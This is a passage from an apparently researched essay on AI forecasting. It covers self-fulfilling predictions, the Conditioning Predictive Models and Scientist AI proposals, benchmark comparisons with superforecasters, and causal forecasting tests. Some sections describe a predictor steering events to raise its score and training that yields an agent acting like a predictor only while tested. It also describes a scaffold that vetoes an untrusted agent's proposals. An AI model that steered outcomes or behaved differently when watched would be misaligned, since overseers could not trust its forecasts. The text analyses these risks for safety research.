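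The method needs a lot of data. If one answer in a hundred goes unread, collecting 1,000 graded forecasts takes 100,000 questions. People also go without those unread answers, sometimes when they badly need them. Leaving fewer answers unread reduces that loss but slows learning.

The answers also describe a slightly different world, one in which nobody received them. The river town would get a forecast of 0.3, the chance if nobody warned it, and would open its gate. The warning is useful even though the chance then falls to 0.1. But someone who asks "Will our plan succeed if we follow your advice?" learns little from an answer that assumes nobody received the advice. The random device also has to be secure, because a system that could influence it would have a new way to improve its score.

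### When a predictor imitates an agent

A predictor may also imitate an agent when nobody has asked it to. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem in language models used purely to predict text. A user might, for example, give such a model the title page of an excellent future paper on AI safety and let it predict the rest.

The danger is that the model might conclude that an AI wrote the paper. Suppose that only 1 per cent of papers with such a title page come from a powerful AI, but an AI is 500 times as likely as a person to write one this good. The chance that an AI wrote it is then

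$$\frac{0.01 \times 500}{0.01 \times 500 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 0.83$$

An accurate predictor would therefore mostly write what that AI would write. If the AI had harmful aims, the paper might contain a subtly bad plan, even though the predictor had no aims. The risk is greater when the user requests better work, because a person is less likely to have written it.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a situation in which a human author is much more likely than an AI one, and asking only for work that skilled people could plausibly do, though this limits the benefit of a superhuman predictor. They also warn about self-fulfilling predictions, and about training that produces an agent which behaves like a predictor only while developers are testing it. Developers couldn't tell such an agent from a real predictor by its good forecasts, since both would give the same answers during testing.

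### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI* in 2025 to avoid these problems. The system is designed to explain the world instead of imitating people. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, users can ask about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. This resembles Armstrong's remedy, but the condition that nobody reads the answer is part of the question, so no random device is needed. The method works only if the system has learned enough about cause and effect to work out what would happen without its influence.

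In their 2026 paper on a "disinterested" predictor, Bengio and colleagues formalized part of this idea. The predictor's target is the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a set of starting beliefs. Its training text separates claims from facts, so a user can ask whether a safety plan would work instead of asking for the next page of a paper by an unknown author. This avoids much of the imitation problem.

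The central condition, *consequence invariance*, is that training must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This includes choosing which saved version to release, so the company that compared two versions in twenty towns would have broken the condition. In the formula for the bank run, training may correct errors but must leave out the reward for changing the event.

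The predictor may still learn what its answers would cause. A user can ask, "If we publish 99 per cent, what is the chance of a run?" and training can teach it to answer correctly. The developers may also add the results of past forecasts to a later dataset, as ordinary observations. But they may not prefer one predictor over another because its forecasts led to a better-looking world or a better score in live use.

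The formal definition uses symmetry: if two futures are interchangeable given everything known about the past, swapping them should make no difference to the training. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a move to the right equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the counter toward position 5 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the counter is to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right, and its forecasts would still be correct.

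A symmetry condition rules this out. Left and right are interchangeable in this world, so a predictor that treats them alike must predict 1/2 when the counter is at zero, whereas the one steering towards 5 would predict 3/4. But a predictor that always pushed the counter back towards zero would satisfy the condition, because its behaviour stays the same when left and right are swapped. The condition therefore blocks only some kinds of steering, as the paper acknowledges. It also helps little with the bank run, because a run and an ordinary day are not symmetric in this way.

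### What the proof assumes

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, with safety checks in place, would raise the chance of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. The limit is

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If all the predictors that training could start from are grouped by how well they fit the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were also a billion, the limit would be 1, so it would provide no guarantee of safety.

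The proof is a few lines long, and the main argument is about whether C and R are small. Consequence invariance is a reason to expect a small C, because training doesn't directly reward the predictor for being dangerous. For R, the paper argues that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In its example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If the misjudgements were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

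The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent, and they could easily be related. A predictor that underestimated the harm done by flattery might misjudge all 10,000 replies for that one reason, which is more likely than 10,000 independent errors. The paper says its argument could fail if dangerous errors coincide with common ones. Nobody can yet calculate C or R for a real system, but finding many dangerous predictors in tests would show that a claimed R was too small.

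The result also covers only dangers from the predictor's own hidden aims, not those from ordinary errors or deliberate misuse. It measures harm by the probabilities that the data support, so a danger the data don't reveal would not count. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, the easiest way to give a predictor broad knowledge. No one has yet shown that a predictor built without one could compete with the forecasting systems already in use.

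### Agency in the scaffold

In the 2026 design, the scaffold controls what is published. For the bank, it would query the predictor about the effects of publishing each possible answer and compare them with the effect of publishing nothing. It measures the difference in log-odds, where an event's log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance of a run is 5 per cent when nothing is published, publishing a forecast of 99 per cent raises the log-odds by about 7.5, while publishing 5 per cent leaves them unchanged. A rule that blocks any substantial increase would stop the first forecast and allow the second.

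The rule prevents the panic because somebody decided that a run is bad, a value judgement that people could reasonably disagree with. For example, if the bank is already insolvent, a calm forecast may help it attract deposits that it will never repay. The advantage of the design is that the judgement is in code that an auditor can read, instead of somewhere in a trained network.

Checking each answer separately may not be enough. A thousand forecasts could each raise the chance of some harm by an acceptable amount but together raise it a great deal. The paper therefore has to assume that a perfectly honest predictor's answers would be safe as a whole, and it leaves the proof to whoever builds a particular system.

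The scaffold can also turn the predictor into part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues allow a scaffold to take proposals from an untrusted agent and use the predictor to veto the harmful ones. They accept that the combination may be an agent even if the predictor isn't. An auditor who reads the scaffold's code would learn the rule for vetoing proposals but not what the untrusted agent is trying to achieve.

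Even a fully readable scaffold can have a bad goal. A town council could connect an honest predictor to a program that lists the possible settings of a flood gate, uses the predictor to find which would most improve the council's chances of re-election, and starts the motor. Every probability might be correct, and the predictor might have no goal of its own, but the combined system would still be an agent, and it could flood farmers' pasture to help the council win.

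## How AI forecasters compare with the best human forecasters

Graders can compare an AI's forecast with a person's because both are probabilities, however much agency went into researching them. The usual human standard is the *superforecaster*, someone selected for an unusually accurate forecasting record. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that these experts did barely better than chance, but that Tetlock later described a small group of people who did much better.

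By 2026, the best AI systems roughly matched top human forecasters on two separate tests. It is much less clear whether they are better, or whether any forecaster could be much better.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions about future events. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from templates and public data such as share prices. The other half are *market questions* from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people have already bet on the answer or forecast it. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

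The human scores come from a single occasion. On 21 July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered a set of questions, and the institute uses their median forecasts. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score by subtracting a measure of the question's difficulty. For a market question, this is the squared error of the market price *m* on the day when forecasts are due:

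$$\text{Adjusted score} = (p-y)^2 - (m-y)^2$$

The adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, so a negative average means that the forecaster beat the market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's published data, looked at the 57 market questions from 2024 that now have answers. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. A system with a Brier score of 0.06 on easier questions would have a worse adjusted score, +0.01, if the market scored 0.05 on those questions.

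Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute has to estimate their difficulty statistically. In its simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the ordinary Brier score.

Since March 2026 the institute has published its results on a scale called the Brier Index:

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$$

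A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100. Harford gives these figures for autumn 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Language models with no special tuning | just over 61 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |

Someone could also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to everything that happened and a 31.1 per cent chance to everything that didn't, so even superforecasters are much closer to guessing than to certainty.

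### From a one-year gap to parity

In January 2026 superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 points of Brier score, which the Forecasting Research Institute described as about a year of progress. AI scores had improved from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, to 0.102 for xAI's Grok 4.20, which answered its questions a year later. At that rate of 0.015 points a year, AI would close the gap a little under fourteen months after October 2025. The institute itself projected parity in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

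In July 2026, a few months before the central estimate for when this would happen, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would give the humans a lead at least this large about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values for two entries from xAI were 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's was 0.14.

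A test can also fail to find a difference because it has too little data. The superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions rests on 57 answers, and Dominus puts its 95 per cent interval at −0.0354 to −0.0016, or about 0.017 either way, which is as large as the gap in January. Collecting more AI forecasts can't reduce this uncertainty because it comes from the human score. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

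AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement because they often concern new, one-off events, while dataset questions may mostly require looking up numbers.

The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, and Harford reported that it was gathering more. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the institute, still cited the July result as the evidence of parity on ForecastBench in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (19 November 2026). So the comparison seems to depend on the human forecasts from 2024 for now.

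### How fair the human baseline is

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied to the announcement within about a week. In *Not So Fast*, it objected that the institute had compared AI systems that keep improving with people who forecast once, two years earlier.

Superforecasters' performance in 2024 is still a meaningful standard for AI systems, but the comparison is difficult because the humans and the AI systems answered different questions. Dominus checked whether the mix of market questions in 2024 raised or lowered the superforecasters' score. The mix could matter because forecasters generally do better relative to the market when the price is near 50 per cent. Adjusting for the mix moved the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This is reassuring about the market questions, although the check doesn't cover the dataset questions.

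Good Judgment's complaint about working conditions is stronger. The superforecasters mostly worked alone, had many questions to answer in a short time and rarely updated their forecasts. They usually discuss and revise their forecasts, and research has found that teams forecast better than individuals. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight superforecasters answered each question, while even Good Judgment's most basic commissions use at least 16. ForecastBench can therefore show that AI has matched superforecasters under these conditions, but a well-run team might still be better than AI.

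A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd. This favoured the humans, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. The humans had less of this advantage over Cassi, whose system also combines several models.

The choice of questions is a separate problem. Good Judgment argues that many market questions can be answered largely from existing data. A sports database provides much of the answer to the question about Messi and Ronaldo, and climate records do the same for whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients are more likely to ask about a new kind of crisis for which few records exist. They also want forecasts of quantities, such as how many refugees will cross a border, while ForecastBench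 includes only yes-or-no questions. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems also had trouble writing good forecasting questions. They assumed the existence of data that nobody collects and left it unclear what would count as a "yes".

ForecastBench does have these limits, but they don't show that AI would do worse than the best human forecasters on the questions it leaves out. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, says that AI hasn't equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients, but admits that the sample is small.

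Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system that relied heavily on market prices did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100 per cent chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was for a time below 90. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but if the market was at 92 per cent, the superforecasters' Brier score was better than the market's by only 0.0064. The Federal Reserve normally makes only eight such decisions a year, so it would take a very long time to tell good judgement from boldness this way.

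### Whether anyone beats the market price

A forecaster can get a good score on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market price. The question set includes the price from ten days before the forecast is due, and many systems see it in their prompts. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 these prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The superforecasters also saw prices, and one wrote that a price of 36 per cent seemed about right.

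Dominus worked out what score a forecaster would get by copying the price. The institute runs its own baseline models with and without the price, which gives a useful comparison:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
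| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best entry | 76.6 |

When the baseline models weren't shown the market price, they did little better than someone who answers 50 per cent every time. Seeing the price helped them a lot, but they would have done better still by submitting it unchanged as their forecast. These models lack the research tools that the leading systems have, so the result doesn't mean that Cassi's system would do much worse without the price.

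Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because about 90 entries weren't clearly worse than the market, and about two of those should pass an uncorrected test by chance even if none had a real advantage. Two did pass, Cassi's best entry (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

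Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's entry should be judged without the correction because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's entry, which the institute singled out in July because it had already done well on market questions.

The test is also harsher than Dominus's summary suggests. The summary compares entries with the price given in the question set, but the adjusted score uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084). On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored better than the price in the question set, though some of those leads must be luck.

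An AI forecast can still be useful when the market price is more accurate. According to *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, the system described in Bridgewater's 2025 report, *AIA Forecaster*, was less accurate than the price on busy markets, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the price alone. So the system must have had some information the price didn't reflect.

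This also helps explain how AI companies could make money on markets that most AI systems can't beat on average. A benchmark grades a forecaster on every question, but a trader can ignore 95 accurate prices and bet on the five that look badly wrong. Software can also check hundreds of markets a week. One founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Astral Codex Ten reports that the founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because the system had already taken the easy money.

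### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids ForecastBench's main weakness by giving humans and AI systems the same questions at about the same time. Its early 2026 tournament, described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, had 173 bots and 297 scored questions on subjects from elections to petrol prices. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their past accuracy, answered 99 of the questions.

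The ten best bots formed a team. Metaculus chose them by their scores on the questions that the professionals did not answer, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The score for a question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Head-to-head score} = 100 \times \ln\frac{P_{\text{bots}}}{P_{\text{professionals}}}$$

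If the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 80%, the bots score −28.8 if the event happens and +69.3 if it doesn't. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had 90 minutes at the end of those three days and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The shorter time was probably not much of a handicap, since a bot may need only a few minutes.

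Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest score in the series:

| Round | Bot team's score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | (p = 0.935) |

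On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means it was about 0.3 per cent lower. The p-value of 0.935 means two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94 per cent of the time.

The series shows uneven progress. The bots did worse in the first half of 2025 than in 2024, and nearly all the improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026. The professionals may have improved too, or the questions may have suited them better for a while. The change from spring to summer 2026 is too small to interpret.

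Individual results looked better for the humans. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. A team of bots could still nearly equal a team of professionals, probably because taking a median helps most when forecasters make different mistakes. The professionals could see each other's forecasts, so they probably made more of the same mistakes. A large team isn't enough, however. The median of all 274 bots in the summer round scored −12.08 because most of them were much weaker than the best ten.

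Professional forecasters were still ahead of AI in both of Metaculus's 2026 rounds, but their lead had almost disappeared. In July 2026, however, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus as a place where professionals had beaten AI by a large margin in every comparison.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a tournament open to anyone, including bots. In the spring 2026 Cup, humans came first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. For the summer Cup, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning.

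On 20 August, with Metaculus's summer Cup still in progress, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, 40 more than the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. In November, Alexander cited the Cup as a case of AI forecasters equalling or beating top humans. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

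A single Cup is weak evidence because it has only about 50 questions. Only two of the ten best humans in spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer tournament. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches.

Rankings in the Cup also depend on who takes part. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but many entrants answered only a few questions. Metaculus explains that the bot also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

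### Whether there is much room above the best humans

Parity could be a brief stage before AI moves far ahead, or it could be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect the second, predicting that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. Human limitations left machines a lot of room to improve in chess, but Kapoor and Narayanan think that most of the error in geopolitical forecasting comes from chance in the events themselves, and that trained humans have already removed nearly all of the rest.

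If a forecaster gives probability p to an event whose true probability is q, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², and lower scores are better. Suppose the governing party has a 0.7 chance of winning each of a hundred elections. A perfect forecaster would say 0.7 each time and have an expected score of 0.21, while a person who said 0.75 would have 0.2125. If this difference in score were all that mattered, superhuman skill would be almost worthless.

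But the "true" chance depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose obscure local data could divide those elections into 50 where the governing party has a 0.95 chance and 50 where it has a 0.45 chance. Someone who used the data could reach an expected score of about 0.148, so some of the error that had seemed irreducible was due to missing information. The room for improvement over human forecasters therefore depends on how much useful evidence humans miss or combine badly.

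AI systems can look at more evidence than human forecasters can. De Neufville says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. For one question in the Cup, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. However, evidence that takes people a lot of work to find may add little to the forecast.

Daniel Reeves, a co-author of a 2010 study of prediction markets, argues that they often add very little to a simple statistical model. The study found that markets predicted American football games only about 3 per cent better than such a model, and cinema takings about 6 per cent better. If thousands of people betting money could barely improve on a simple formula, most of the remaining error may be chance.

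In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that football is close to the worst case because sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games unpredictable. Moving from a simple formula to a market also improved the football forecasts half as much as knowing the two teams' past records did, which is quite a lot. On Metaculus, professionals beat a constant guess of 50 per cent by about 0.13 points of Brier score, compared with 0.04 for the market in football. Political events therefore seem considerably more predictable than games.

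Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated part of this reply by repeating the analysis for games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which are less like coin tosses. The market's advantage was still small.

Alexander also tries to estimate how good AI forecasters could become. On a scale where professional superforecasters score about 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, analogies with earlier improvements in forecasting and chess give limits of 56, 65 and 85. If a market gave 50 per cent to an event that later happened, forecasters at those limits would, on average, move the price to 54, 56 and 62 per cent respectively. Alexander calls the numbers napkin maths, and they depend entirely on the choice of analogy. They are more useful for showing that even a very large lead over humans might look small on any one question.

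The record of Samotsvety, a team of exceptional human forecasters, seems to me better evidence than the analogies. Alexander puts the team at 40 to 50 on the same scale. If that is right, ordinary superforecasters aren't at the limit, because other humans have beaten them. But the estimate comes largely from the team's own account of its results, and a reviewer thought 40 was more realistic than 50.

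Alexander gives about a 70 per cent chance that AI will far surpass top humans. But he admits he has found no decisive refutation of Kapoor and Narayanan. He regards forecasting as a test of their wider view that humans are near the limit in many important skills.

### What would settle the dispute

The results so far fit both views, since both expect AI to reach the human level. A decisive test would need humans and AI systems to answer the same geopolitical questions at the same time. The humans would need to work in teams, because Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction is mainly about teams. They would also need to be limited to simple tools, because top forecasters already use AI for research, and a team that relied on a frontier model could keep up with AI without showing anything about human ability.

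Hiding the market price would help too. A system that mostly follows the price will stop improving once it matches it, and this plateau could easily look like a limit on forecasting itself.

Detecting a small difference between AI and human forecasters would require a large test. In Metaculus's spring round, which had 99 questions, the confidence interval extended about 3.6 points either side of the score. With the same amount of noise, a measured lead of 1 point would need about 1,300 shared questions to be statistically significant, but a lead of 5 points would need only about 50. Current tournaments could therefore detect a big AI lead quite quickly but might miss a small one for years. The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on how big a lead counts as "meaningful".

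Kapoor and Narayanan would look right if AI forecasters stayed level with human teams over several generations of models while those models kept improving at other tasks. A lead over human teams that kept growing with each generation would be strong evidence against their view. Alexander expects the evidence to be fairly clear by mid-2027 and decisive a year later.

### What parity measures

Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute used different human experts, questions and scoring rules, and both found AI close to the best humans in 2026. Neither needed to know how anyone wanted to use the forecasts. This is good evidence that people can measure event forecasting separately from the choice of goals and actions.

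The measurement still covers a whole system, including its research and any market prices it used, rather than predictive ability alone. Both tests also consist mostly of ordinary questions about what will happen, so they provide little evidence on whether AI can forecast the effects of a decision.

Alexander estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind systems that specialists built for forecasting. Most of the skill therefore seems to come from the general model, and specialists add a smaller amount.

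The date on which AI "matched the best humans" depends on the exact test:

| Result | Date |
|---|---|
| Team of the ten best bots within 2 points of the Metaculus professionals | Spring 2026 |
| AI matches superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions | May 2026 |
| AI ranks above superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions | End of June 2026 |
| One bot beats all ten Metaculus professionals | Not by summer 2026 |
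| Bot team significantly ahead of Metaculus professionals | Not by summer 2026 |

The successes all came within about six months of each other, so any of them gives roughly the same date for when AI forecasting became good. The choice between them matters much more for judging whether AI has surpassed humans, because the professionals were still slightly ahead on the shared questions.

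## Forecasting events versus forecasting the results of one's own actions

By 2026, AI systems roughly matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about what will happen. An agent, however, needs to know what would happen if it took each available action. A forecaster can predict events perfectly and still be wrong about this.

### Seeing and doing

An *unconditional forecast*, P(y), is the probability of an event *y* without further assumptions. A *conditional forecast*, P(y | x), is the probability of *y* given that someone observes *x*. An *interventional forecast* is the probability of *y* if someone makes *x* happen, regardless of *x*'s usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)).

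Suppose the river town employs operators who watch the weather and open the flood gate when they expect trouble.

| | Heavy rain (half of all days) | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| How often operators open the gate | 90% | 10% |
| Flood risk with the gate open | 0.2 | 0 |
| Flood risk with the gate closed | 0.6 | 0 |

The gate is open on half of all days. Heavy rain falls on 90 per cent of those days, so the flood rate with the gate open is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Heavy rain falls on only 10 per cent of the days when the gate is closed, so the flood rate on those days is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Floods are three times as common when the gate is open, because the operators open it when a flood is likely.

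To find the effect of the gate, imagine that someone sets it without looking at the weather. Heavy rain still falls on half of all days, so the flood risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 with the gate open and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 with it closed. If *z* stands for the weather, the two calculations are

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

They differ only in the last term. Seeing an open gate is evidence of heavy rain, but opening the gate doesn't make it rain.

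At the earlier costs of 100 for a flood and 15 for opening the gate, the expected cost calculated from the observed rates is 33 with the gate open and 6 with it closed. A town that relied on these figures would keep the gate closed every day and lose an average of 30 a day, compared with 19.5 when its operators look at the sky to decide.

A forecasting tournament wouldn't expose this problem. Suppose it tells forecasters each day whether the gate is open and asks for the chance of a flood. Someone who answers 0.18 and 0.06 has an expected Brier score of 0.102 (lower is better). Someone who answers 0.1 and 0.3 gets 0.134, which is worse than the 0.106 they would get by ignoring the gate and answering 0.12 every day. The second forecaster gave the probabilities that reflect the gate's effect on flooding, but the scoring rule is right to penalise them because the question was about flooding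 when the operators decide whether to open the gate.

### AI systems and conditional questions

The original design of the ForecastBench tournament included some questions about how events go together. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, gave language models 1,000 questions, half of which were *combination questions*. These pair two events, such as a recession and a record high for the American stock market, and ask for the probability of each combination. One can get a conditional forecast from the answers by division:

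$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \text{ and } y)}{P(x)}$$

In the river town, an open gate and a flood occur together on 9 per cent of days, and dividing 0.09 by 0.5 gives 0.18. Even with perfectly accurate answers, this division does not give the 0.1 that the town needs. Karger and colleagues also left combination questions out of the 200 they gave to people, because expert forecasters are expensive, so superforecasters' scores on that set cannot serve as a human benchmark for conditional forecasting.

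The Forecasting Research Institute later tested conditional questions directly. According to Alexander, who talked to people there, it found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The systems seemed not to fully understand what conditional questions meant. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement. In November 2026 they still thought AI was worse at this than top superforecasters, and they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, and the models it describes are a year old, so it is better evidence that a gap exists than of its current size.

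Real events can't confirm a forecast of the difference an intervention makes, because we see the outcome of only the action that was taken. If a town opens its floodgate and stays dry, nobody can observe what would have happened with the gate closed.

### Replaying a simulated world

A computer game can be replayed from a saved point. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a pilot from the Forecasting Research Institute, used Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the *Civilization* series, in which rival civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The researchers stopped each game at turn 60 and gave language models a written report on it. They then loaded the saved game, changed one thing, let the computer players continue, and scored the models' forecasts against what happened in the altered game.

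The pilot tested two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models in the main comparison forecast the altered games better, on average, when they knew about the change. But in a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, the change of government raised the model's Brier score to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. Adding a meaningless condition to the question left the score almost the same (0.165, against 0.169 without one), so the model was clearly responding to the change itself.

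Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) expanded the pilot in November under the same title, *ForecastBench-Sim*. They replayed each saved position 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happens closely estimates its true probability *q*, which nobody can observe in real life. They could therefore score a forecast *p* by (p − q)², which leaves out the part of the Brier score that comes from chance.

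In the conditional test, 24 models each forecast an event in Freeciv, learned one true fact about the intervening turns, and forecast the same event again. The right answer was how often the event happened in the replays where that fact held. When the fact changed the right answer by more than 0.05, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

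| Forecast after learning the fact | Average error, (p − q)² (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Average of the 24 models | 0.119 |
| How often the event happened in other games | 0.064 |
| True probability before learning the fact | 0.015 |

The last row suggests that most of the models' error came from not knowing how the game was likely to go, rather than from difficulty with conditional reasoning. A forecaster who knew the true starting probability and ignored the new fact would have done about eight times better than the models. The experiment therefore can't show that AI has a special weakness with conditional questions.

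To test forecasts of interventions, Lee and colleagues used Starsim, a program that simulates epidemics. They gave the models data from the first 20 days of an outbreak among 5,000 simulated people and had them forecast the number of new infections by day 40 or 60. In some versions, 25, 50 or 90 per cent of people received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every vaccination question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and models with greater general ability tended to do better.

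This is interventional forecasting, but of a fairly easy kind. The prompt stated that the vaccine cut the chance of infection by 95 per cent per exposure, so the models only had to work out the consequences, rather than infer the vaccine's effect from records in which the people most at risk had been the most eager to get it. Even without vaccination, only seven of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations that used the same report.

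Seventeen of the models also had ForecastBench scores. Models with better scores tended to do better on the vaccination questions, with a correlation of 0.45, but the 95 per cent interval is wide, from −0.14 to 0.88. There might therefore be anywhere from no carry-over to almost complete carry-over of skill from forecasting real events to forecasting the effects of interventions.

### Good forecasts and good advice

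Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, a larger Freeciv study, compared the two skills more directly. Eleven language models forecast quantities and events, inferred hidden facts such as how aggressive a civilisation was, and predicted the effects of edits to the saved game. The researchers ran each game with the edit, without it, and with a *placebo*, a change that should make almost no difference. They scored predicted effects as

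$$\text{Capture} = 1 - \frac{\sum |\text{predicted effect} - \text{actual effect}|}{\sum |\text{actual effect}|}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting no effect scores 0. If an edit raises a civilisation's income by 10 and a model predicts 25, the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5, even though the model got the direction right.

In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, and nine scored below −0.3. Claude Opus 5 did best, at −0.08. Most models predicted the direction of change better than chance but overreacted, and they moved their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real edits. GPT-5.6 Sol scored +0.13 when Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual on the game, compared with −0.60 without them. Random variation between replays limited even an ideal forecaster to about +0.39, but this doesn't fully explain the models' low scores.

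The study then tested whether the models' advice helped an agent playing the game. Four models commented on the agent's plans in 36 games, and the researchers compared the results with those of plans the agent reviewed itself. The percentages below show how far each adviser got from the bottom reference score to the estimated ceiling.

| Adviser | Change in the agent's game score | Forecasting quantities and events | Predicting effects of edits | Inferring hidden facts |
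|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.40 | 29.7% | 19.0% | 26.0% |
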